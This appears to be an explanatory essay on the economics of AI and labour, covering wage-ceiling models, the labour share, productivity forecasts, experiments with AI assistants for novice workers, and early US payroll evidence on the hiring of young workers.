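The price of AI can cap wages even if nobody loses a job. If only builders can make AI (α = 1), no substitutable worker changes jobs. At A = 3, AI does as much of the work as they do, and their pay is 45% lower than before. This case is probably more realistic than the α = 0.5 example, in which five eighths of substitutable workers are building AI at A = 3. Jackson and Kanik acknowledge that the AI industry may never employ many people, but argue that the price of AI would still affect wages.

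The losses in the model are large partly because substitutable workers can't become nurses or managers, or move into kinds of work that don't exist yet. The model also assumes that everyone stays employed and changes jobs without cost. A monopoly in AI would slow the changes. Since output rises throughout, taxes could in principle leave every group better off.

### How firm is the ceiling?

If lower prices raise demand enough (the Jevons effect), firms may need more workers even though each task takes less of their time. This can save jobs, but it can't raise the ceiling on wages while AI can do any amount of the work at the same price. If an insurer's customers make twice as many claims, the insurer can send the extra ones to AI for $2 each, so it has no reason to pay handlers more. Extra demand raises pay when AI does only part of a job and the rest still needs a person.

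*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes one study which found that freelance translators completed fewer tasks and earned less after ChatGPT's release, while web developers completed more tasks and earned more. Another study it covers found that demand for freelance software and web development jobs fell by 21% relative to manual work. Both findings could be right if fewer clients hired developers but the developers who found work could do more of it.

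The translation results only partly support the ceiling. As Google Translate added languages, the number of routine translation jobs fell by 13–20% and translators' earnings fell, but prices did not change significantly, whereas a strict ceiling predicts lower prices. The most likely explanation is that machine translation was nearly free, so no translator would match its price. Clients who found it good enough left, and those who stayed needed something better and paid the usual rate. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, more than a third of the translators who responded had lost work to generative AI, and over 40% reported lower income, according to *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026). People who have lost work may be more likely to answer such a survey.

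People can also escape the wage ceiling by moving to tasks that AI does less well. In an example from *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), AI is twice as productive as people at some tasks and a tenth as productive at the rest. People do the remaining tasks as long as their wage is between half and ten times the hourly cost of running AI. If that cost is $4 an hour, the ceiling is $2 in the tasks AI does best and $40 in the others. The $40 ceiling applies to anyone who can do both, but it drops to $8 if AI becomes half as productive as people at those other tasks and its cost stays the same. If AI could do every kind of work, people would have no better task to move to.

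*Will AI Make Workers Better Off?* (Carpena and Galle, 2026) models how workers move between occupations across the US economy. It estimates that language models, the technology behind AI assistants, could raise real income by about 8.7% and increase real wages in every occupation, with the smallest wage gains for administrative staff and scientific technicians. As people leave the exposed occupations, the pressure on pay there eases and spreads to the jobs they move into. Carpena and Galle scaled the productivity gains from an experiment with management consultants to other occupations, and they describe these assumptions as strong. The model also treats AI as only a partial substitute for workers, and a much weaker one in some occupations than in others.

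Jackson and Kanik predict large losses for workers and Carpena and Galle predict none, although AI makes the economy richer in both models. The models differ on whether AI can completely replace someone's work and whether that person can get a job that AI can't do. If workers can move to such jobs, even a very low wage ceiling hurts only those who stay in jobs AI can do.

Some buyers will pay extra for a person, as Restrepo notes about customer service. If they would pay $1 more per claim, the most that the handlers who serve them can earn rises from $20 to $30 an hour. All handlers benefit only if there are enough such buyers. If those buyers need 600 handlers and 1,000 want the work, the other 400 will offer to do it for less, and pay will drift back toward $20.

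Legal liability raises the wage ceiling for every claims handler. If one AI claim in 500 leads to a $1,000 legal settlement that a person would have avoided, liability adds $2 to the cost of each claim, bringing it to $4 and the ceiling to $40 an hour. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) includes this effect in a model where organisations assign each task based on both cost and risk. Once AI makes fewer costly mistakes than people do, liability lowers the ceiling instead. A law that requires a person to make a decision removes the ceiling on that decision, however good AI becomes.

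The ceiling applies to a task only if firms can buy that task separately. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) distinguishes separate tasks, which have one market price for everybody, from tasks within a job, whose value depends on the worker's mix of skills. A hospital can't easily hire one nurse to talk to a patient and another to notice that he looks ill, so cheap AI conversation doesn't put a ceiling on a nurse's pay. But according to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), AI can take a task out of a job whose tasks are loosely connected, leaving the worker with a narrower job, while tasks that depend heavily on one another tend to stay together.

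Translation seems to have been a weak bundle of tasks. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how agencies now use machines to translate and ask translators to correct the text, often in fragments without context. Correcting usually takes less time and skill than translating. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theory of how firms group steps into jobs, predicts that when AI takes over a chain of steps, the worker needs only enough skill to check the result, and the job's wage falls accordingly. Narrower tasks also make it cheaper to give one person several, so firms may end up with fewer, broader jobs.

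Better AI can also raise the pay of people who solve problems AI can't. In *The Turing Valley* (2024), Ide and Talamàs model AI that is strong in one dimension of a problem and weak in another. In the simplest version, a worker's wage equals their chance of solving a problem that AI has failed to solve. Suppose AI solves 40 problems out of 100 and people can solve 30 of the other 60, or 50%. If AI learns to solve ten more that people couldn't solve either, people can solve 30 of the remaining 50, or 60%, and their pay rises. If it instead learns ten that people could solve, they can solve only 20 of the remaining 50, or 40%, and their pay falls. In the model, progress where AI is already strong always raises pay, while progress where it is weak adds both kinds of problems and can raise or lower pay.

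## Can average wages rise while workers' share of income falls?

Average pay equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share, so it can rise while the labour share falls, as long as output per worker grows fast enough. Whether AI has that effect depends partly on how easily it can replace workers.

### The elasticity rule

Suppose firms install 10% more AI capital (the chips, software and models that do AI work) and employ as many people as before. Firms put the extra AI to less and less valuable uses, so its price falls relative to wages. The size of the fall depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour:

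fall in AI's price relative to wages ≈ rise in AI relative to labour ÷ elasticity

If the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is 2, a 10% increase in the amount of AI lowers its price relative to wages by about 5%. Total income from AI therefore grows relative to pay, and the labour share falls. A call centre that can send almost any call to either AI or a person is an example, because it always has another good use for more AI.

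If the elasticity is 0.5, the relative price falls by about 20%, which more than offsets the 10% increase in quantity. Income from AI falls relative to pay, and the labour share rises. For example, suppose an engineering firm uses AI to draft designs, and an engineer must approve each one. Once the engineers are busy all day, further drafts are nearly worthless and an hour of an engineer's time becomes very valuable.

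If the elasticity is exactly 1, the price falls by 10%, the two changes cancel, and the shares stay the same. So more AI capital lowers the labour share if the elasticity is above 1 and raises it if the elasticity is below 1. The wage can rise in all three cases.

### What 10% more AI does to pay

Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, calculates the effect on both the wage and the share. In this model, AI and labour do tasks together, with the help of physical capital such as buildings and vehicles:

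output = (physical capital)^α × [labour^ρ + (φ × AI capital)^ρ]^((1−α)/ρ)

Here α is physical capital's share, φ is the productivity of AI capital, and ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity between AI and labour. If physical capital and hours of work don't change, 1% more AI capital has these effects, in per cent:

- output changes by (1 − α) × s
- the labour share changes by −ρ × s
- the wage changes by (1 − α − ρ) × s

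Here s is AI's share of the income that AI and labour earn together. By the pay identity, the change in the wage is the sum of the output term, which is the productivity effect, and the share term, which is the displacement effect.

Yango sets α at 0.33 and σ at 2, which makes s 0.206. With these values, 10% more AI capital raises output by 1.38% and the wage by 0.35%, and lowers the labour share by 1.03%. The table uses the same formulas for other elasticities, with α and s unchanged.

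| Elasticity between AI and labour | Output | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.38% | +2.06% | +3.44% |
| 1 | +1.38% | 0 | +1.38% |
| 2 (Yango's baseline) | +1.38% | −1.03% | +0.35% |
| 3.03 | +1.38% | −1.38% | 0 |
| 5 | +1.38% | −1.65% | −0.27% |
| Perfect substitutes | +1.38% | −2.06% | −0.68% |

The wage falls only if the elasticity exceeds 1 ÷ α, where α is physical capital's share of income. With α at a third, this limit is about 3, and at elasticities between 1 and 3 workers earn more but receive a smaller share of income. If α were a half, the limit would be 2 and the baseline wage gain would vanish.

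With s at 0.206, AI earns about 14% of all income, far more than today. If it earned a tenth as much, every number in the table would be a tenth as large. But AI capital is growing much faster than 10% a year. Yango cites an estimate that US spending on AI computing more than doubled each year in 2024 and 2025.

The weakest step in Yango's argument is the claim that an elasticity above 3 is implausible. Most of the estimates Yango cites lie between 0.4 and 0.7, and the highest is about 1.3, but they measure how readily firms replace workers with capital in general, most of which needs people to run it. Yango acknowledges that direct estimates for AI are scarce. Jackson and Kanik assume that AI is a perfect substitute for some workers, and under that assumption the wage falls in Yango's model too.

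### Is the labour share too high for workers' own good?

AI can also lower the labour share by becoming able to do tasks that only people could do before. This can happen even if the elasticity is below 1, because it changes who does the work as well as how much AI there is. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a falling labour share is more likely to raise the average wage than to lower it.

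They start from the pay identity, measured per hour. They assume constant returns to scale, meaning that an economy with twice the capital and twice the hours produces twice as much. Output per hour then depends only on capital per hour, k, and on how production divides income between capital and labour. If λ is the labour share:

wage = λ × output per hour (k, λ)

A lower labour share, λ, reduces the wage directly because workers get a smaller share of output, but it can also raise output per hour because capital does more of the work. If λ is very low, wages are close to zero whatever the output. Under some mathematical conditions, the wage is highest at one labour share between 0 and 100%, which depends only on k. Further automation can raise wages if the labour share is above that level, but would lower them if it is below.

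Autor and Kausik then estimate that the labour share is above the wage-maximising level in all twelve industrial countries they study, using US data for 1954–2019 and data from about 1995 for Japan and ten European countries. In the United States, they estimate that a 1% fall in the labour share (for example, from 60% to 59.4%) raises the average wage by 2.4%. The US share fell by about 0.1% a year, and they attribute 15.7% of real wage growth over the period to that fall. In the other countries the share rose slightly, which by their estimate slowed wage growth by about 6%.

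The US estimate looks too large. For the wage to rise by 2.4% when the share falls by 1%, output per hour has to rise by about 3.4%. If the share fell because machines took over tasks worth 0.6% of output, a saving of 27% on those tasks would add only about 0.16%. (The 27% is an average from early experiments with AI.)

The estimates also depend on the unit of labour. In the simplest version of their equation, with an elasticity of 1:

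output per hour = A × k^(1−λ)

wage-maximising labour share = 1 ÷ ln k

With $200 of capital per hour worked, the wage-maximising labour share is 19%, so a country with a labour share of 60% could gain from much more automation. The same economy has $3.33 of capital per minute worked, which gives a wage-maximising share of 83%, so the country would lose from more automation. The choice of unit can't change whether automation helps workers. The answers conflict because the equation holds general productivity, A, constant while λ changes, and that assumption means something different in each unit. Autor and Kausik's fitted equation corrects for other elasticities but keeps the term that depends on the unit, so their finding about the twelve countries and the 16% figure are weak evidence. The theorem is sound, but it doesn't show which side of the peak a country is on.

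Even if the estimates were right, they would be averages. If a tenth of workers lost 30% of their pay and the rest gained 3.7%, the average would rise by about 0.35%, as in Yango's baseline. Autor and Kausik warn that some wages may fall and that inequality would probably rise, because few people own much capital. They also assume that firms compete. If the labour share falls because firms gain market power, wages fall because output doesn't rise to compensate.

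Autor and Kausik estimate an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the other countries, though the second figure is imprecise and could be slightly above 1. When the elasticity is below 1, adding capital raises the labour share. But these estimates come from the era of lorries and machine tools, so they may be a poor guide to what happens when capital can also write reports and answer customers.

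### Automation that saves little

Automation may not raise the average wage if it displaces many people and saves little money, as with the technologies Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so". In Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), if the amount of capital in the economy is fixed, automation raises the average wage only when output grows by a larger percentage than the share of workers' tasks that machines take over.

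If AI takes over 5% of workers' tasks, the displaced workers move into the other 95%, and each remaining task gets about 5% more labour. The average wage then holds steady only if output also grows by about 5%. Workers earn 60% of income, so the automated tasks cost about 3% of output. A 27% saving on them raises output by only 0.8%, so the average wage falls.

Average wages can rise while workers' share of income falls if firms can add capital without paying a higher return on it. Suppose output is 100, of which capital earns 40 and workers earn 60. Automation raises output to 100.8 with the same workers and machines. If the return on capital stays the same, capital still earns 40 and workers earn 60.8, so average wages rise 1.3%. Firms may then install more machines at that return. If this raises capital's income to 42.2 and output to 103, workers still earn 60.8, but their share has fallen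 from 60% to 59%.

So the average wage falls only if the return on capital rises enough to take more than the whole gain. When automation saves little, a small rise is enough. In the example, workers end up worse off if capital's income rises from 40 to 41 on output of 100.8. In standard growth models, people save and invest until the return is back at its old level. Acemoglu points to newer work in which the return tends to stay higher after automation. A limited supply of AI chips could also keep it higher, because firms can't quickly install more AI if chip makers are already producing all they can.

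AI that helps workers without replacing them can also lower their share of income. If every worker gets 10% more done per hour and the amount of capital doesn't change, output rises by about 6%. Buyers don't easily switch from one kind of task to another, so the price of the tasks that people do falls. With the values Acemoglu uses, the wage rises by only about 2% and the labour share drops from 60% to just under 58%.

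### Acemoglu's forecast and its record

Acemoglu also forecast how large the gains from AI would be. He measured them by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined amount of labour and capital. For small changes, a result called Hulten's theorem says that the gain in TFP is the share of the economy affected times the average cost saving there. His estimate for ten years was:

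20% of tasks exposed to AI × 23% of those worth automating × 14.4% average cost saving = 0.66%

The 14.4% is the 27% saving on labour costs, reduced because labour is only part of total costs. Acemoglu thought even 0.66% was probably too high, since the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI. Assuming about a quarter of the exposed tasks are hard and AI saves only a quarter as much on them, he lowered the forecast to 0.53%. He also predicted that AI would widen the gap between capital and labour income without raising wages much. By contrast, a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast that he quoted was that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth.

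The inputs to Acemoglu's forecast are now old. The 27% came from early studies of AI assistants, before agents could take on long tasks, and the 23% came from a study of computer vision. Because the formula multiplies its three inputs, doubling them all gives 5.3% over ten years, or about half a percentage point a year. Acemoglu also left out faster scientific research, which he thought unlikely to matter within a decade. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticises the forecast for omitting the ways AI could matter most. But in June 2026 Acemoglu still expected a gain of about 0.55%, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

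US productivity growth varies too much from year to year for the data to confirm a forecast annual gain of 0.07 percentage points. Total factor productivity grew by 3.9% in 2021, fell by 1.1% in 2022 and then grew by 1.6%, 1.5% and 0.8% in the next three years, according to the *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series in FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database.

Acemoglu's ten-year forecast may have been much too low. Total factor productivity grew by an average of 1.3% a year from 2023 to 2025, compared with 0.6% from 2007 to 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026). If AI caused a third of that difference, it produced Acemoglu's ten-year gain in three years. But growth slowed in 2025 while AI was spreading, which would be surprising if AI were the main cause of the faster growth. Lichtenberg's *Fed study* (2026) also reports that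 St. Louis Fed researchers searched 490,000 company earnings calls and found a surge in talk about AI productivity, but not in AI productivity itself.

The figures for 2026 are stronger, but they measure output per hour, which also rises when workers have more equipment. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The first estimate was 3.6%, and Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, notes that quarterly figures are volatile. Growth over the whole year was 2.4%. Since late 2019 it has averaged 2.3% a year, above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947. Goldman's forecast would mean growth of about 3%.

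Economist Erik Brynjolfsson has bet fellow economist Robert Gordon that this measure will average more than 1.8% a year from 2020 to 2029, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Given growth so far, Brynjolfsson would lose only if it averaged less than about 0.8% a year for the rest of the decade. Winning the bet wouldn't show that AI caused the growth, because the period includes the rebound from the pandemic and three years before firms could have used ChatGPT.

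Average real hourly pay rose by only 0.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, far less than productivity, while the labour share fell to its lowest level since the series began in 1947. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) release three months earlier, real hourly pay was 0.1% lower than a year before. None of these figures separates the effect of AI from other changes.

### What would need measuring

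The effect of AI on average pay depends partly on how much firms save on each task they give to AI, after paying for checking and rework, and on how many of workers' tasks they hand over entirely. Average pay will probably rise if firms save a lot on a few tasks and fall if they save a little on many, at least until they can add capital. Experiments measure how much faster people finish a task, without separating AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them.

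Firms' accounts could be used to estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour. If AI gets cheaper relative to wages and a firm's AI bill still grows relative to its payroll, the elasticity is above 1. In the Bain figures on corporate AI use, token prices halved while use grew 5.5-fold. If nothing else had changed, that would imply an elasticity of about 2.5, a little below the limit of 3 in Yango's model. The true figure is probably lower, because better models and new customers also raised use. A good estimate would follow the same firms over time, compare prices for the same quality of work, and include the firms' payrolls.

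Economists could use the return on AI capital to judge whether firms can add AI without paying more for it. If chips become plentiful and the return goes back to normal, the average wage should rise even if automation saves little. If the return stays high, economists would also need to find out why, because a chip shortage would ease as chip makers built more factories, but market power could keep the return high for much longer.

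## Which workers would lose and which would gain?

Even if average pay rises, AI will help some workers and hurt others. Leigh notes in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (2026) that new technology tended to favour people with more education or expertise, which once gave economists a fairly reliable guide to who would gain. AI assistants may favour beginners by passing on what experienced workers know. But employers pay extra for a skill partly because few people have it, so a tool that gives it to everyone could lower the pay of those who spent years learning it.

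### How much AI helps beginners

An experienced customer-support agent knows what to ask when a customer describes a fault badly. She probably couldn't write that knowledge down as rules, but an AI system can learn it from records of good and bad conversations, then suggest the right question to someone who started last month.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied an AI assistant for customer-support agents at a large company that sells business software. The assistant followed agents' chats with customers and suggested replies, which the agents could edit or ignore. The company introduced it in stages, which let the economists compare agents who had it with agents who didn't. The study covered 5,172 agents.

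Customer-support agents with an AI assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour, mainly because each chat took less time and they could handle more chats at once. Less experienced and less skilled agents resolved about 30% more. Agents who had been in the job for two months and used the assistant did as well as agents who had been there for more than six months and worked without it. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

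Beginners also seem to have learned from the tool. When it broke down, agents who had been using it still did better than they had before getting it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. The messages of less skilled agents became more like those of skilled ones.

The agents all worked in one occupation, so the study doesn't show whether AI narrows gaps between people with different levels of education. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, tested this with 1,174 adults in Argentina. Each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a business problem and had to work out the cause from a short report and propose a solution. The researchers gave randomly chosen participants an assistant running on GPT-4.1, a much weaker model than those on sale in late 2026.

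Without AI, the more educated group (people who had completed more than half of a degree or similar course) scored 0.548 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) higher than the less educated group. With AI, both groups did better and the gap fell to 0.139, about a quarter of its original size. When everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI, less educated participants who had used the assistant did a little better than those who hadn't, but they were still 0.2 standard deviations behind the more educated participants who had used it.

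Participants who relied heavily on the assistant did well on the main task even if they put in little time and effort. An employer might conclude that AI could do most of the work without either group.

Findings differ on whether AI narrows gaps. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found faster service and happier customers, but also signs that the tool disrupted the work of the best agents. By contrast, Cruces and colleagues cite research by Daniotti and colleagues on more than 160,000 software developers, in which the gains went mostly to experienced ones. They also cite an experiment by Otis and colleagues that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. It had no clear effect on average, but businesses already doing well gained and those doing badly lost. Unlike the experiments above, this one measured revenue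 and profits.

In the model in *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025), the same technology can produce both patterns at different stages. Suppose a beginner needs 20 minutes to diagnose a support problem and 20 to fix it, while an expert needs 10 minutes for each. AI can only do the diagnosis, and each worker uses it once it is at least as fast as they are.

| AI's diagnosis time | Beginner's time per problem | Expert's time per problem | Expert's output relative to beginner's |
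|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 min | 20 min | 2.0 |
| 10 min | 30 min | 20 min | 1.5 |
| 5 min | 25 min | 15 min | 1.7 |
| 1 min | 21 min | 11 min | 1.9 |

At first, AI helps only beginners. Once it is faster than experts too, both groups use it, and the gap in speed between them depends increasingly on how quickly they correct its work. If experts were three times as fast at making corrections, their lead would end up larger than it was before AI. Experiments with early assistants may therefore have found a narrowing of the gap that better assistants will reverse, unless the assistants learn to make the corrections too.

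### Why more output may not mean more pay

The customer-support and Argentine studies measured output, not pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages, total demand for workers or whom the company hired. In the Argentine experiment, participants competed for gift cards worth up to about $18, but only against people with the same education level and access to AI. A third of each group won the full prize, a third won half and a third won nothing, so AI raised scores at both education levels without changing the average prize at either.

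A narrower gap in output can still lead to very different wages. Suppose a firm pays support agents $8 for each problem they resolve, though companies don't pay people that way. Beginners resolve 20 a day and earn $160, while experienced agents resolve 30 and earn $240. An AI assistant then raises the beginners' output by 30%, to 26 a day, and leaves the experienced agents at 30.

If few people can do the job even with AI, firms compete for beginners and keep paying $8 per problem. Beginners then earn $208 a day and experienced agents still earn $240. But if plenty of people will do the job for $160 a day, each problem costs the firm only $6.15. Experienced agents, who solve 30 problems a day, then earn about $185, a 23% pay cut, and beginners gain nothing.

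In both cases the experienced agents' lead shrinks from 50% to 15%. The experiments can't distinguish between the two cases because they differ in how many people want the job and how much more support customers buy when it gets cheaper.

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that expertise earns good pay only if it is both useful and scarce. Air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both prevent collisions, but controllers earn about $145,000 a year and crossing guards about $40,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days, while a controller needs years of training.

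Taxi driving shows what can happen when a skill stops being scarce. Ride-hailing apps such as Uber removed the need to know a city's streets and, in many places, to hold a special licence. Between 2000 and 2018, the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States rose by around 60%, and their earnings fell relative to the average. Existing drivers were worse off, but many people got a job they couldn't have had before. AI could do the same to other occupations in which knowledge keeps newcomers out.

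### Which tasks AI takes over

AI can also make expertise scarcer. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that automation's effect on a job's pay depends on whether it removes the job's hard tasks or its easy ones. In their model, anyone who can do a hard task can also do every easier one, and workers must be able to do every task in their job that machines don't do.

If software takes over the easy tasks in a job, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people can do it and those who can earn more. If it takes over the hard tasks, more people qualify and pay falls. The same task can be hard in one job and easy in another. Proofreading, for example, is a specialist skill for an editorial assistant but a routine task for a professor.

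Their main example compares US accounting clerks with inventory clerks, whose work computers partly automated. Computers took over simple bookkeeping from accounting clerks, leaving them the problem-solving, and took over tracking and price calculations from inventory clerks, leaving them the counting and stocking.

| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
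|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

In 1980, inventory clerks earned about 9% more than accounting clerks. By 2018, accounting clerks earned 46% more than inventory clerks, but their number had fallen by about a third.

Other things could explain part of the difference. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting jobs may have disappeared because firms needed only so much accounting, and fewer clerks could do it once each worked faster. Online retail probably created many inventory jobs regardless of how much skill they required. And if the least skilled accounting clerks left, average pay would have risen even if nobody got a raise.

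Evidence from 303 US occupations makes the pattern more convincing. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) measured expertise by how rare and specialised the words in official task descriptions were. When an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation between 1980 and 2018, its pay rose by 18%. Employment tended to move the other way. They also calculated how each occupation's requirement would have changed if it had lost all its 1977 routine tasks. This calculation used only information from before most of the computerisation, and it predicted which occupations later gained or lost pay.

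The theory predicts that AI will have opposite effects on people in the same profession. For senior programmers, writing standard code is an easy task that takes time away from design, so they should gain when AI does it. For junior programmers, the same work is the hardest they do and the main reason to hire them, so they should lose. Autor and Thompson expect starting pay to fall, but they think more people may enter the field, including some with little technical skill who know what they want to build.

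The customer-support tool looks more like the inventory clerks' case, because it supplied much of the knowledge needed to solve problems and left agents to deal with customers and judge its suggestions. If so, pay for experienced agents should fall and the job should become easier to get.

The theory assumes that people still do the tasks that machines don't. If AI can do a junior programmer's whole job, making the job easier won't create any openings.

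### The UK model: narrower wage gaps, wider wealth gaps

The experiments and the expertise theory are about pay. Many professionals also own shares, pensions and property, so a fall in their salaries needn't make them poorer. The UK model by Rockall and colleagues, from an IMF working paper, covers both pay and wealth. It uses a survey of the jobs, incomes and assets of 28,588 employees in 14,780 households from April 2016 to March 2020.

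The economists classed occupations as exposed if they were among those that overlap most with AI's abilities, which together account for 30% of all hours worked. About 60% of workers near the top of the income distribution (the 90th percentile) were in exposed occupations, compared with 15% of those near the bottom (the 10th percentile). Low earners were the most exposed to earlier automation.

In the model, each group of workers earns:

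wage = share of the group's tasks done by people × the group's weight in production × total output ÷ number of workers in the group

If AI cuts the share of a group's tasks that people do from 60% to 50%, the group's wage falls by 17% before counting output growth. The rest of the economy also becomes more productive, and in the baseline case output grows by 10.6%, which reduces the loss to about 8%. A group whose tasks AI doesn't take over gets a 10.6% raise. Since AI mostly takes over the tasks of high earners, the wage gap between high and low earners narrows.

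Demand for capital also rises, which raises the return on shares and other assets owned mostly by high earners. For those at the very top, the extra income from capital more than makes up for lower salaries.

The table shows the changes in each scenario. A higher Gini coefficient means more inequality.

| Scenario | Wage Gini | Wealth Gini | Capital's share of income | Output | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
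| Past automation, 1980–2014 | +2.05 | +6.89 | +5.5 points | +9.6% | +0.2% |
| AI only replaces workers (baseline) | −1.73 | +7.18 | +5.5 points | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| AI also raises the value of some workers' tasks | −0.22 | +7.16 | +5.5 points | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| The same, with extra productivity gains | −0.22 | +7.16 | +5.5 points | +12.2% | +1.6% |
| Firms choose how much AI to use | −3.91 | +13.67 | +10.2 points | +20.7% | −0.5% |

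Wage inequality hardly changes when AI also helps some workers, because it helps middle and high earners most. In the last scenario, firms save more by automating expensive work, so they adopt far more AI than in the baseline and both effects become stronger.

The effects in the table depend on assumptions taken from past data, so they aren't forecasts of how large AI's effects will be. In the three scenarios where firms don't choose how much AI to use, the economists assumed that capital's share of income would rise as much between 2014 and 2048 as it had between 1980 and 2014. In the last scenario, they assumed that the price of AI would fall by 80%, as the price of industrial robots had. The comparison between AI and past automation is more useful than any single number, because it shows how much the effects depend on whose work the technology takes over.

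The model also assumes that nobody becomes unemployed or changes occupation. A displaced lawyer stays a lawyer on lower pay. If she took an office manager's job instead, she would compete with people who earn less, and some of the downward pressure on pay would shift to them. Wage inequality would then fall by less, or even rise. Unemployment could have a similar effect, since the measure of wage inequality would exclude people who lost their salaries.

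The widening wealth gap also depends on the economists' assumption that savings don't grow enough to bring the return on capital back down.

The model treats everyone in an occupation as equally exposed, so it can't show whether beginners would catch up with experienced colleagues. If they did, wage gaps could narrow further, but this could also happen through lower pay for experienced workers.

### The risk to each group

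In the experiments, beginners gain most from an assistant, but they are at risk if AI can do the work firms used to hire them for. According to Leigh, there are hints in US payroll data that hiring of young workers has slowed in exposed occupations. Such a slowdown would not fit the prediction that jobs attract more people when they become easier.

Fewer junior jobs would also mean fewer experienced workers later. Autor and Thompson point to medical residencies, apprenticeships and flight simulators as other ways to gain experience, and expect new ones to appear if AI removes entry-level jobs. Some training of this kind is unpaid or charges fees, so its cost could move from employers to beginners.

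If the equalising argument is right, mid-career professionals would lose, since part of their pay reflects experience that an assistant could supply to others. Under the expertise theory, they gain if AI takes over their paperwork and lose if it takes over their judgement. If AI lets nurse practitioners diagnose complex conditions, for example, doctors' pay may fall and nurse practitioners' may rise, though licensing rules could delay both changes.

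In the UK model, professionals lose salary but may gain as investors. Those with high salaries and few assets, such as a young solicitor with a large mortgage, would be among the worst placed. A final-salary pension wouldn't help much, because its payments don't rise with the return on capital.

New kinds of expert work may not help the workers who lose out to AI. More than six in ten US workers in 2018 had specialities that didn't exist in 1940. But according to Acemoglu and colleagues, much of the new work since 1980 has been in professional, technical and managerial jobs, while automation displaced mainly factory and office workers. Few of the displaced workers had the education for the new jobs. British weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century, decades before wages in general rose much.

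The experience of accounting clerks is only partly reassuring for routine office workers. The clerks who stayed earned more because computers couldn't do the harder part of the job. AI assistants can now do some of that work, such as explaining a discrepancy or drafting a reply to an angry supplier. If they take over enough of it, the remaining clerks' work could become easier and worse paid, as the inventory clerks' did, or they could lose their jobs altogether.

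Manual workers look safest in the UK model. In the baseline, low earners' wages rise because the economy grows and AI leaves most of their tasks unchanged. When AI also helps other workers, low earners gain less, and some of their wages may fall. Displaced office workers could also compete for low earners' jobs, but the model excludes this.

AI could threaten the pay of skilled manual workers even without robots. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a headset that guides an untrained person step by step through repairing an aircraft. Certified US aircraft mechanics, whose median pay is about $79,000, would then earn less even if airlines hired more people to do repairs. A different tool could make mechanics' training more valuable by helping them diagnose rare faults and handle paperwork. Newer mechanics might then compete for work that used to go to the most experienced.

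## What do employment and pay records show so far?

If AI lets firms manage with fewer beginners, payroll records should first show a drop in hiring. In the United States and Denmark, employers have hired fewer young people in the occupations where AI is most useful. But total employment has barely changed, most studies find no change in pay, and nobody has yet established how much of the drop in hiring is due to AI.

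### Young workers on US payrolls

Much of the US evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that together employ more than 26 million workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026, revised from a paper a year earlier) follows a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The paper divides occupations into five groups by exposure, using GPT-4's ratings of how much of each occupation's work a language model could do.

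The records show no widespread job losses. Employment at the firms covered grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Between 2022 and 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with a shortfall of 15% in July 2025. This doesn't mean that a fifth of these workers lost their jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

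The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers in the most exposed occupations. Young workers' chance of leaving or losing a job has fallen since 2022, at least as much in those occupations as in the least exposed ones. The fall in hiring is compatible with the experiments in which AI helped beginners most, because a firm that gets more work out of each beginner may need fewer of them.

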